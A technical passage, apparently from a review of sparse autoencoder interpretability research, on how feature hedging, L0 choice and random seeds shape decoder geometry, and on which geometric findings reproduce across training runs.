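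### The sign of the mixing

This also happens when features don't form a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs on two features that could each occur alone. When feature 2 was more common with feature 1 (20%) than without it (10%), the latent for feature 1 included a positive component of feature 2. When they swapped the two percentages, the component was negative. When the features were independent, the latent learned feature 1 exactly.

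A short calculation gives all three results. Suppose the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. When it is silent, the SAE can output only its decoder bias, so the best bias is the average activation without feature 1. When the latent fires, its direction has to supply the difference between that average and the average with feature 1. The best direction, before scaling to unit length, is therefore

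$$\mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{w}_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\,\mathbf{w}_2$$

The bracketed term is 0.1 when the features are positively correlated, −0.1 when they are anti-correlated and 0 when they are independent. In the independent case, the calculation also predicts a bias of $0.2\,\mathbf{w}_2$, because feature 2 occurs 20% of the time, and the trained SAE learned that bias.

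When two features are positively correlated, a strong L1 penalty can prevent hedging, unlike in the hierarchical case. A latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. Hedging was visible at a penalty weight of 0.001 and gone at 0.1. When the features were negatively correlated, the penalty didn't stop the latent from mixing in a negative component of feature 2, because that component never makes the latent fire more. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features under either correlation, so correlation alone doesn't cause hedging.

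### When L0 is too low

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this in a toy model with five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so two are active on average. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

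They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary to rule out a bad starting point as the cause. Training still moved the latents away from the correct features. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but none of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, they gained a negative component of feature 0. The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and disappeared at zero correlation. It also grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

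Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Take an input on which features $i$ and $j$ are both present with strength 1, but only latent $i$ fires. Tilting latent $i$ slightly toward feature $j$, to $\mathbf{w}_i + 0.05\,\mathbf{w}_j$ before scaling, lowers the squared error on this input by about 0.1. On inputs where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is absent, the same tilt raises the error by only 0.0025. The decrease is proportional to the tilt and the increase to its square, so some small tilt always lowers the overall error.

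The proof covers tied autoencoders without bias terms. It implies positive mixing between any two features that ever occur together, even by chance, but in the experiments, uncorrelated features don't mix and anti-correlated features mix negatively. The decoder bias probably explains the difference. It already supplies the average amount of each feature, so tilting latent $i$ toward feature $j$ helps only if latent $i$ tends to fire when more than the average amount of feature $j$ is missing.

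In the 50-feature model from the first section, an L0 of 5 affected every latent, especially those for common features. The trained dictionary had a lower error than the correct one whenever L0 was below the true value of 11. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting error against L0, and on such a plot a method that found the true features would look worse than one that mixed them.

The damage is also hard to undo by raising L0 later in training. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many of the autoencoder's latents were still wrong at the end. The autoencoder learned the correct features when they began at 20 and lowered L0 to 11.

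### When L0 is too high

With an L0 of 18, the same 50-feature model also produced mixed latents, though many latents were still correct. Reconstruction error can't be causing the mixing this time, because the correct dictionary reconstructs everything when enough latents are active. A more likely cause is that other dictionaries can also reconstruct everything.

For example, suppose the latent for feature 1 has the direction $\mathbf{w}_1 - 0.5\,\mathbf{w}_2$, before scaling, and the latent for feature 2 is correct. When feature 1 occurs alone, both latents fire, the second at half strength, and the output is

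$$(\mathbf{w}_1 - 0.5\,\mathbf{w}_2) + 0.5\,\mathbf{w}_2 = \mathbf{w}_1$$

The reconstruction is perfect, as it is for feature 2 alone and for both features together. The only drawback is one extra active latent on some inputs, which an L0 of 18 allows. The two decoder directions now have a cosine of −0.45, although the features are perpendicular and nothing in the data requires a negative component.

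So setting L0 too low should distort features differently from setting it too high. At low L0, mixing follows the correlations between features because this lowers the reconstruction error. Reconstruction error doesn't steer the mixing this way at high L0, which also fits the finding that an autoencoder can recover from an L0 that starts too high.

### Looking for the right L0

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the dictionary. Their $c_{\text{dec}}$ is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

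$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain a component of the same feature, the latents become less perpendicular to one another and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest at that L0 when the 50 features had only 40 dimensions and so overlapped a little themselves.

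They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. It had a clear minimum for Llama, as in the toy model, but for Gemma it was almost flat over a long range around the minimum. An L0 near 200 also gave the best results on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that test how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept.

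Most open SAEs have a lower L0 than this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of those listed on Neuronpedia, an online library of SAEs, had an L0 below 100. They put the right value for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b at 200 to 250. The Gemma Scope dictionary with the "short" latent has an L0 of 59.

However, an L0 of 200 may not suit every dictionary or concept. In the previous section, latents for first letters did best at an L0 of 25 to 100. Those dictionaries came from a different collection, many of them had fewer latents, and spelling is only one kind of concept. Dictionary size matters because a smaller dictionary covers fewer features, so fewer of its latents should be active. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 25 latents for the 50-feature model, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and some mixing remained even at that L0.

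The right L0 may also differ between latents of the same dictionary. In BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 with an L0 of 750, most decoder directions had small dot products with a typical activation, which suggests little mixing, but a separate group had large ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent, performed better at a high L0.

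They recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly to rule out values that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low, and using it alongside other tests where those exist. They examined only a few layers, and they assume that every feature is a single direction, so the measure is untested on features that are manifolds.

$c_{\text{dec}}$ changes little when latents form tight clusters. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If a dictionary of 32,768 latents fell entirely into groups of 33, with a cosine of 0.5 within each group, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise by only about 0.0005, because hardly any pairs belong to the same group. A visible rise therefore means that mixing is spread across much of the dictionary.

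### How much hedging is there in language models?

To measure hedging in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. Their score is the size of the change along the new latents' directions, minus the same measure along random directions.

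A single latent added to one SAE on Gemma-2-2b came to represent CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, the score fell steeply as size increased but never reached zero.

L0 made little difference to this score, except that BatchTopK autoencoders did somewhat worse when L0 was very low. The score can stay nearly flat while $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply because the two measure different things. The score detects parts of features that had no latent before. When L0 is too low, a latent can also absorb parts of features whose own latents aren't selected to fire, and adding more latents doesn't change how many may fire. The L0 values also ranged only from about 5 to 200, so the comparison didn't include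 a dictionary well above the elbow.

### From co-occurrence to angles

Suppose that two perpendicular features often occur together and that each latent takes on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the other feature. Their decoder directions, before scaling, are $\mathbf{w}_1 + \varepsilon\mathbf{w}_2$ and $\mathbf{w}_2 + \varepsilon\mathbf{w}_1$, so the cosine between them is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

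An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 tilts each direction by less than three degrees and gives a cosine of 0.10. That is already higher than the cosine of about 0.09 that a latent would typically have with its nearest neighbour in a dictionary of 32,768 random directions. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 gives a cosine of 0.38. For small tilts, the cosine is proportional to the tilt, whereas for siblings that absorb a weak parent it is proportional to the square of the tilt.

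Hedging can also link features that have no tendency to occur together. In the five-feature model, features 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, but their latents both contain some of feature 0. If these components are $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the cosine between the two latents is $\gamma_1\gamma_2$. This is positive when both components are negative, so two latents can move closer together because their features are both negatively correlated with a third. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". A latent for tax law might well contain one too. The effect of one shared component would be far too small to see, but two latents could share many, because most topics in a large body of text are negatively correlated with most others.

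Training an SAE with too low an L0 would give concepts that occur together similar decoder directions even if the network's own features were all perpendicular. Similar directions alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the network stores related concepts close together. This is a concern for reports of regions in a dictionary where latents tend to fire together, such as the "functional lobes" discussed later. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would like to use the effect in reverse, inferring from the decoder which features are correlated. That would work only to the extent that the angles come from the statistics of the text and not from the network's own arrangement of features.

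### Networks may do the same thing

However, the network itself may place co-occurring features close together. In toy models studied by Elhage and colleagues, correlated features became perpendicular if there was room. With less room they ended up side by side, and with still less the network kept only their sum. Anti-correlated features tended to take opposite directions. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that co-occurring features in a real network could be perpendicular too.

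In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion with more realistic data. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained an autoencoder to compress these lists into a few hundred dimensions. The autoencoder stands in for the network, and no SAE is involved. Every word is a feature with a known direction.

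With 200 dimensions, the words clustered by meaning. With 800 the clusters weakened, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models. Prieto and colleagues explain that keeping features apart takes larger weights. To filter out interference, the network needs a direction of roughly unit length for every feature, and the squared weights add up to about 10,000. If it instead projects the words onto the 200 dimensions along which they vary most, the total is only 200. Interference then becomes useful, because correlated words help to reconstruct one another. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of real chunks that contained it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction.

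This is mathematically similar to hedging. When an autoencoder has too little capacity, minimising squared error shifts its directions toward features that vary together. This applies both to a network with too few dimensions and to an SAE with too few active latents, so similar decoder directions for "December" and "Christmas" could come from either the network or the SAE.

There is also evidence from language models, without SAEs. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word embedding models, which learn one vector per word purely from how often words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their individual probabilities, the dot product of the two vectors approximates

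$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Two words that appear together twice as often as chance have an $M$ of 0.67, and two that do so only at the chance rate have an $M$ of 0. How often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and Karkada and colleagues prove that this puts the months on a circle. They found the predicted shape in word embeddings and inside a large language model. The circle in the word embeddings remained, at moderate dimensions, when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

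Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the argument to categories. Words closer in WordNet appear together more often, so Nava and Wyart predict that the main axes of variation separate broad groups first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. The prediction held for word embeddings and for the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) suggests how this happens in deep networks, since the average effect of attention over a large body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence.

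This evidence makes it quite likely that language models place co-occurring *words* close together, but it is weaker evidence that they do the same with features. A word's vector can be a sum of several features, so the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" would be similar if both contained a "winter" feature, even if all the features involved were perpendicular to one another. A good SAE would then give "winter" its own latent and leave the rest perpendicular. The features themselves are known to be close only in the work of Prieto and colleagues, whose network is a small autoencoder.

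### What an L0 sweep would show

The two explanations predict different results when an analyst trains several SAEs on the same activations and changes only L0. The analyst can test them by measuring, at each L0, how much higher the decoder cosine is for pairs of concepts that occur together than for similar pairs that don't.

| L0 | If the SAE causes the closeness | If the network causes it |
|---|---|---|
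| Far below the elbow | Large gap | Large gap, partly from hedging |
| Near the elbow | Gap mostly disappears | Clear gap remains |
| Far above the elbow | Cosines may rise, but without following co-occurrence | Gap remains, with more noise |

A mixture is possible, and would produce a gap that shrinks as L0 rises and then levels off. The sign of the cosines is less helpful, because hedging gives anti-correlated features negative cosines, and such features also have negative cosines in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

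The analyst would have to measure co-occurrence from labelled text rather than from the latents. When L0 is too low, too few latents can be active at once, so the latents for two features can fire together less often than the features occur together. The analyst would also have to repeat the sweep with larger dictionaries, because hedging caused by a dictionary with too few latents persists at the right L0 and could explain part of any remaining gap. Larger dictionaries reduce this hedging but bring more splitting and absorption. Each setting also needs several runs, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds are less similar when more latents are active, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found for Pythia-160m.

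Synthetic data could show how large a gap to expect from training alone. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average. The features are nearly perpendicular but have built-in correlations and hierarchies. Apart from chance overlaps between features, any link between co-occurrence and decoder cosine in an SAE trained on this data must therefore come from the SAE. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so the test would also include the effect of a dictionary that is too small. Because the correlations are random and much simpler than those of real text, the test can show the shape of the artifact better than its exact size in a language model.

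Choosing the L0 with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ would spoil the test, because it selects the dictionary whose directions are closest to perpendicular. The theoretical case for $c_{\text{dec}}$ assumes that the true features are perpendicular, which is the point in dispute. It would be safer to choose L0 by how well the latents detect labelled concepts, and only then to look at the angles.

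## Which geometric findings survive a change of random seed?

SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different directions, so a cluster or an angle that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the network. To find out what recurs, an analyst first has to match the latents in one dictionary to those in another.

### Matching latents across runs

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run has no connection to latent 12 in another. One solution is to give every latent exactly one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine:

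$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})$$

The other common method takes each latent's nearest neighbour in the second dictionary and counts it as a match if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7. Several latents can therefore have the same match.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14. But different features can still pass this threshold. In the earlier example of colours and shapes, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so nearest-neighbour matching would accept it as the counterpart of either. One-to-one matching would accept it for only one of them, but that match would also be wrong. In practice the two methods rarely disagree. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from one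 to the other, the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if both SAEs converge to the same well-separated features, the probability that the two pairings agree approaches 1 as the data grow. Frequent disagreement is therefore a sign that the SAEs have not converged in this way.

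Some researchers report the average cosine of matched pairs instead of the share above a threshold, and the two numbers aren't comparable. If 60% of latents match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.3, the average is 0.69 and the share is 60%. An average also has to be compared with the value expected by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes briefly trained SAEs whose reconstruction seemed to have converged, although the similarity between their decoders was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

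Two latents with the same direction can also fire on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations, separately removed its match's contribution, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches.

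A cheaper version compares the two contributions at the layer where the SAE reads the activations. The relative error there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' strengths across all the image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With a limit of 0.25, this predicted the result of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. By this formula, two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if they fire on exactly the same patches. A pair needs a cosine of at least 0.87 to have any chance of passing, so many "shared" latents may not be interchangeable.

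The choice of matching method seems to matter less for ranking training methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) got the same ranking whether it matched latents by decoder cosine similarity or by how strongly they fired on 50,000 images.

### How many latents come back?

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160m. Two runs shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The similarities fell into two groups, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the latents in any one run still had no counterpart in the other eight.

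To measure how often each latent reappears across runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs (91 or more) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5% (4 or fewer).

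The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This figure can be compared with the 42% above, because both are the expected share of latents that have a counterpart in one other run. Gerasimov and colleagues report that 9.8% of latents are unstable and 52.2% stable in their comparison of SAE designs, but give 8.0% and 44.7% for the same setting in their comparison of networks and layers. In both comparisons, a large minority of latents reappear in some runs but not others.

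The comparison of designs covers GPT-2 layer 7 with 16,384 latents:

| SAE design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
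| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.)

L1 autoencoders are by far the most stable, and their weaker reconstruction doesn't fully explain why. The L1 autoencoder with an L0 of 91 and the TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 32 explain almost the same share of the variance, but the TopK autoencoder has about nine times as many unstable latents. Similarly, JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 matches TopK at an L0 of 80 in variance explained but has a third as many unstable latents.

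Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite. On Pythia-160m, their TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders had the highest average matched cosine, at about 0.80 for TopK. Dead latents, which never fire, may explain the conflict. They get little training, so their directions stay close to their random starting points and have no counterparts in another run. Song and colleagues' L1 autoencoder had many latents that fired very rarely or never, which lowered its average matched cosine. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra training term that revives dead latents.

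As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents cut the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160m. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, only 1.3% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were unstable, but only 56.3% were stable.

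All these experiments changed the starting weights and kept the order of the data fixed. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's team told them every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection, which many geometric studies use, started from the same random seed. Similarities between Gemma Scope dictionaries for different layers could therefore come partly from their shared starting weights.

### What the unstable latents do

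An analyst could delete the unstable latents and map the rest if they were only noise, and they do matter less than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off $N$ randomly chosen stable latents, or $4N$ unstable ones, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They used more unstable latents because these fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. By those averages, the unstable group still fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group, yet removing it damaged the reconstruction much less. It also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less when the reconstruction replaced the model's activations.

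Unstable latents often detect spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran", while stable ones more often detect phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" or words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. GPT-5, shown only the descriptions, correctly classified 88 out of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

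How often a latent fires partly explains whether it reappears under a new seed. For TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160m, Song and colleagues found an average matched cosine of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. But Paulo and Belrose found many latents that fired often and still had no counterpart.

Some unstable latents have clear meanings. One run in Paulo and Belrose's study had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its match in another run responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Deleting every latent that fails to recur would therefore remove some interpretable ones.

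### Unstable directions, reproducible subspaces

The most important result for geometry is that unstable latents occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions change. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions fills with its effective rank:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

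Here the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the directions. They measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. If all 768 were equal, the effective rank would be 768. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones.

They then took the main axes of the unstable latents in one run and measured how much of the other runs' unstable latents those axes accounted for. The axes accounted for almost as much as the other runs' own axes did. This result is weaker than it sounds, because 450 axes chosen at random would account for 59% of any random direction in 768 dimensions. Decoder directions of all kinds also concentrate in the dimensions where activations vary most, which would increase the overlap.

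Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence by training a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. The classifier reached an F1 of about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared, and it did almost as well on the dictionary from another run. For comparison, labelling every latent "unstable" would score only 0.18 if 10% of latents were unstable. Unstable latents therefore lie in a recognisable region that stays in place when the seed changes.

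Runs with different seeds can find the same region but learn different directions within it. Suppose several features lie in one plane. Their sum is always a point in that plane, and the SAE only has to reconstruct that point. Three latents with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every point with at most two active at a time, and so can three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. If one run learns the first set and another learns the second, every latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart. That is a cosine of 0.5, so all six latents fail the 0.7 test even though both runs found the same plane.

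Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic activations with 32 dimensions and 100 features. Eighty features had random directions in the full space, and the other 20 lay in a shared plane. Each activation was the sum of 8 randomly chosen features, so on average 1.6 came from the plane. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly, but the subspaces they spanned together were more similar between runs than random subspaces would be.

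Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25% match rate. If one run had 20 latents scattered at random in the plane, a latent from another run would have a more than 99% chance of being within 46 degrees of one of them, and so passing the 0.7 test. The low rate suggests that many latents point partly out of the plane or that only a few are in use. In a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, chance matches are very rare, so even a moderate rotation would make latents look unstable.

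The activations contained information about the 20 features that the SAE had not captured. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the stable latents' contributions, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. But this worked only because they knew how many features to look for. Putting the improved directions back into the SAE and retraining the encoder didn't improve the reconstruction.

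They don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. Manifolds are another likely cause, since an SAE can start tiling a curve at any point.

### Neighbours, angles and averages

A list of a latent's specific nearest neighbours is the kind of finding least likely to survive a change of seed. If a latent and its ten nearest neighbours each reappeared in 95% of runs, independently of one another, all eleven would be present in only 57% of runs. Neighbours probably tend to appear or disappear together, which would make the full list more likely to recur, but even then their order can change.

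Angles can change even when every latent has a match. The 0.7 threshold allows a latent and its counterpart to differ by up to 46 degrees, so two perpendicular latents could have counterparts that point in the same direction, though this would be rare. If each counterpart has a cosine of $c$ with its original and the two deviations are unrelated, the cosine between the two latents is multiplied by $c^2$. A cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.25 when $c$ is 0.7, and 0.45 when $c$ is 0.95. An analyst who wants to report an angle should therefore measure it in several runs and give the spread, even if both latents are considered "stable".

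Statistics of the whole dictionary survive much better. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, the effective rank of each group, as a share of the 768 dimensions, had a reported spread of 0.006 or less. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, the matched latents of different SAEs had an average cosine of only about 0.35, but a summary measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable. However, that measure was compared across retrained networks as well as across SAEs of one network.

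These averages can still depend on the training method. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The standard kind is trained to reconstruct the activations, the end-to-end kind only to preserve the network's predictions, and the third kind to preserve both the predictions and the activations in later layers. The standard kind learned similar directions across runs, as did the third kind. The purely end-to-end SAEs differed a lot between runs, so preserving the network's predictions was not enough to determine which directions an SAE learned.

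The average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was also 0.166 lower in the end-to-end SAE than in the standard one, so the amount of clustering in a dictionary depends partly on what the SAE is trained to preserve.

### Reproducible but wrong

Comparing seeds can reveal only errors that differ between them. If the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one, as in the toy model of absorption, every successful run produces the same false cosines. L1 autoencoders have the most stable dictionaries in the table, but nobody has measured how much absorption occurs in those particular dictionaries.

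Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. In their experiments, two runs disagreed more when more latents were active and less after longer training, but absorption becomes rarer with more active latents and more common with longer training. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though they note that the usual test may not work on the feedforward layers they studied. Their argument fits the idea that absorption is a bias shared across runs, which can make them agree.

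L0 raises the same problem, because the most stable setting might also be the most distorted. Among the TopK autoencoders in the table, the unstable share falls from 11.8% to 5.3% as L0 drops from 80 to 32. But an L0 that is too low mixes features that occur together, and since every run trains on data with the same correlations, every run can mix them in the same way.

Song and colleagues recommend using agreement between runs to choose L0. In their synthetic tests, agreement peaked near the correct value. Gerasimov and colleagues' results show no such peak between 32 and 80. The correct L0 for GPT-2 could be below 32, but the estimates of around 200 for two other small language models make that doubtful. Agreement may not peak at the correct L0 in real networks.

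Latents that change between seeds can also be correct. Song and colleagues built data from 80 known features and trained TopK autoencoders with 160 latents. The average cosine similarity between each true feature and its best-matching latent was 0.95, but the average between matched latents from two runs was 0.77. The dictionary had twice as many latents as it needed, so each run could learn different extra ones and still represent all the true features.

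Seed tests are still useful for rejecting findings. For instance, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

### Can pooling or constraints fix the problem?

One remedy is to keep only the latents that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of several runs, skipped any whose cosine similarity with one already collected was 0.7 or more, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its score for short descriptions of latents rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while its score for removing a spurious concept such as gender fell from 0.269 to 0.258. Some of its latents became less reproducible during the training, which suggests that less stable directions help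 with reconstruction.

However, pooling is a poor basis for studying geometry. The rule for skipping duplicates prevents any two latents in the pool from having a cosine of 0.7 or more, so it removes the tightest clusters. Latents that finely tile a manifold or represent very similar subcategories would disappear along with true duplicates. Pooling also can't correct an error that occurs in every run.

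Another approach restricts where the directions can point. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) groups the activations with k-means clustering and averages each group. Every decoder direction must be a weighted average of these group averages, with no negative weights. A relaxed version allows small deviations. On DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for TopK, and the two reconstructed the activations almost equally well.

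Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this agreement to initialization. Every archetypal run started with the same group averages as its decoder, so the dictionaries began identical and little in training pushed them apart. When they gave each run a different random decoder within the same constraint, the runs converged more slowly than ordinary TopK runs. After 50 million tokens on Pythia-160m, the average distance between nearest latents (1 minus their cosine) was 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK.

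When ordinary TopK autoencoders were given the same k-means start, their average matched distance was 0.068 on DINOv2, compared with 0.243 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.112 on Pythia-160m, compared with 0.170. These experiments are small, since one used images of rabbits and the other a single layer of a language model. But they show that agreement between runs at the end of training is weak evidence of stability unless the runs started from different initializations.

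Another problem is that activations are often not centred on zero. If all the group averages share a large common component, their cosines are high whatever else they contain. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.298 between group averages for DINOv2, which fell to almost exactly zero after they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.9 for the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 141.6 for TopK. They treat the low rank as a sign of better organisation, but it could come from the missing centring. Stable rank is the total squared length of the directions divided by the part that lies along their main axis. A value of 5.9 means a single axis holds 17% of the total, as one would expect if most directions contained the mean.

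Fel and colleagues do have evidence that doesn't depend on agreement between runs. They made collages of four objects and checked whether single latents could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was 94.5% accurate, compared with 81.4% for TopK, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the archetypal constraint from that of the k-means initialization.

An SAE that detects objects well also doesn't necessarily get the angles between features right. In the two-number example at the start, a strict archetypal SAE without centring can use only directions between the activations (0, 1) and (1, 1), so it cannot learn (1, 0), even if that is the network's direction for "dog".

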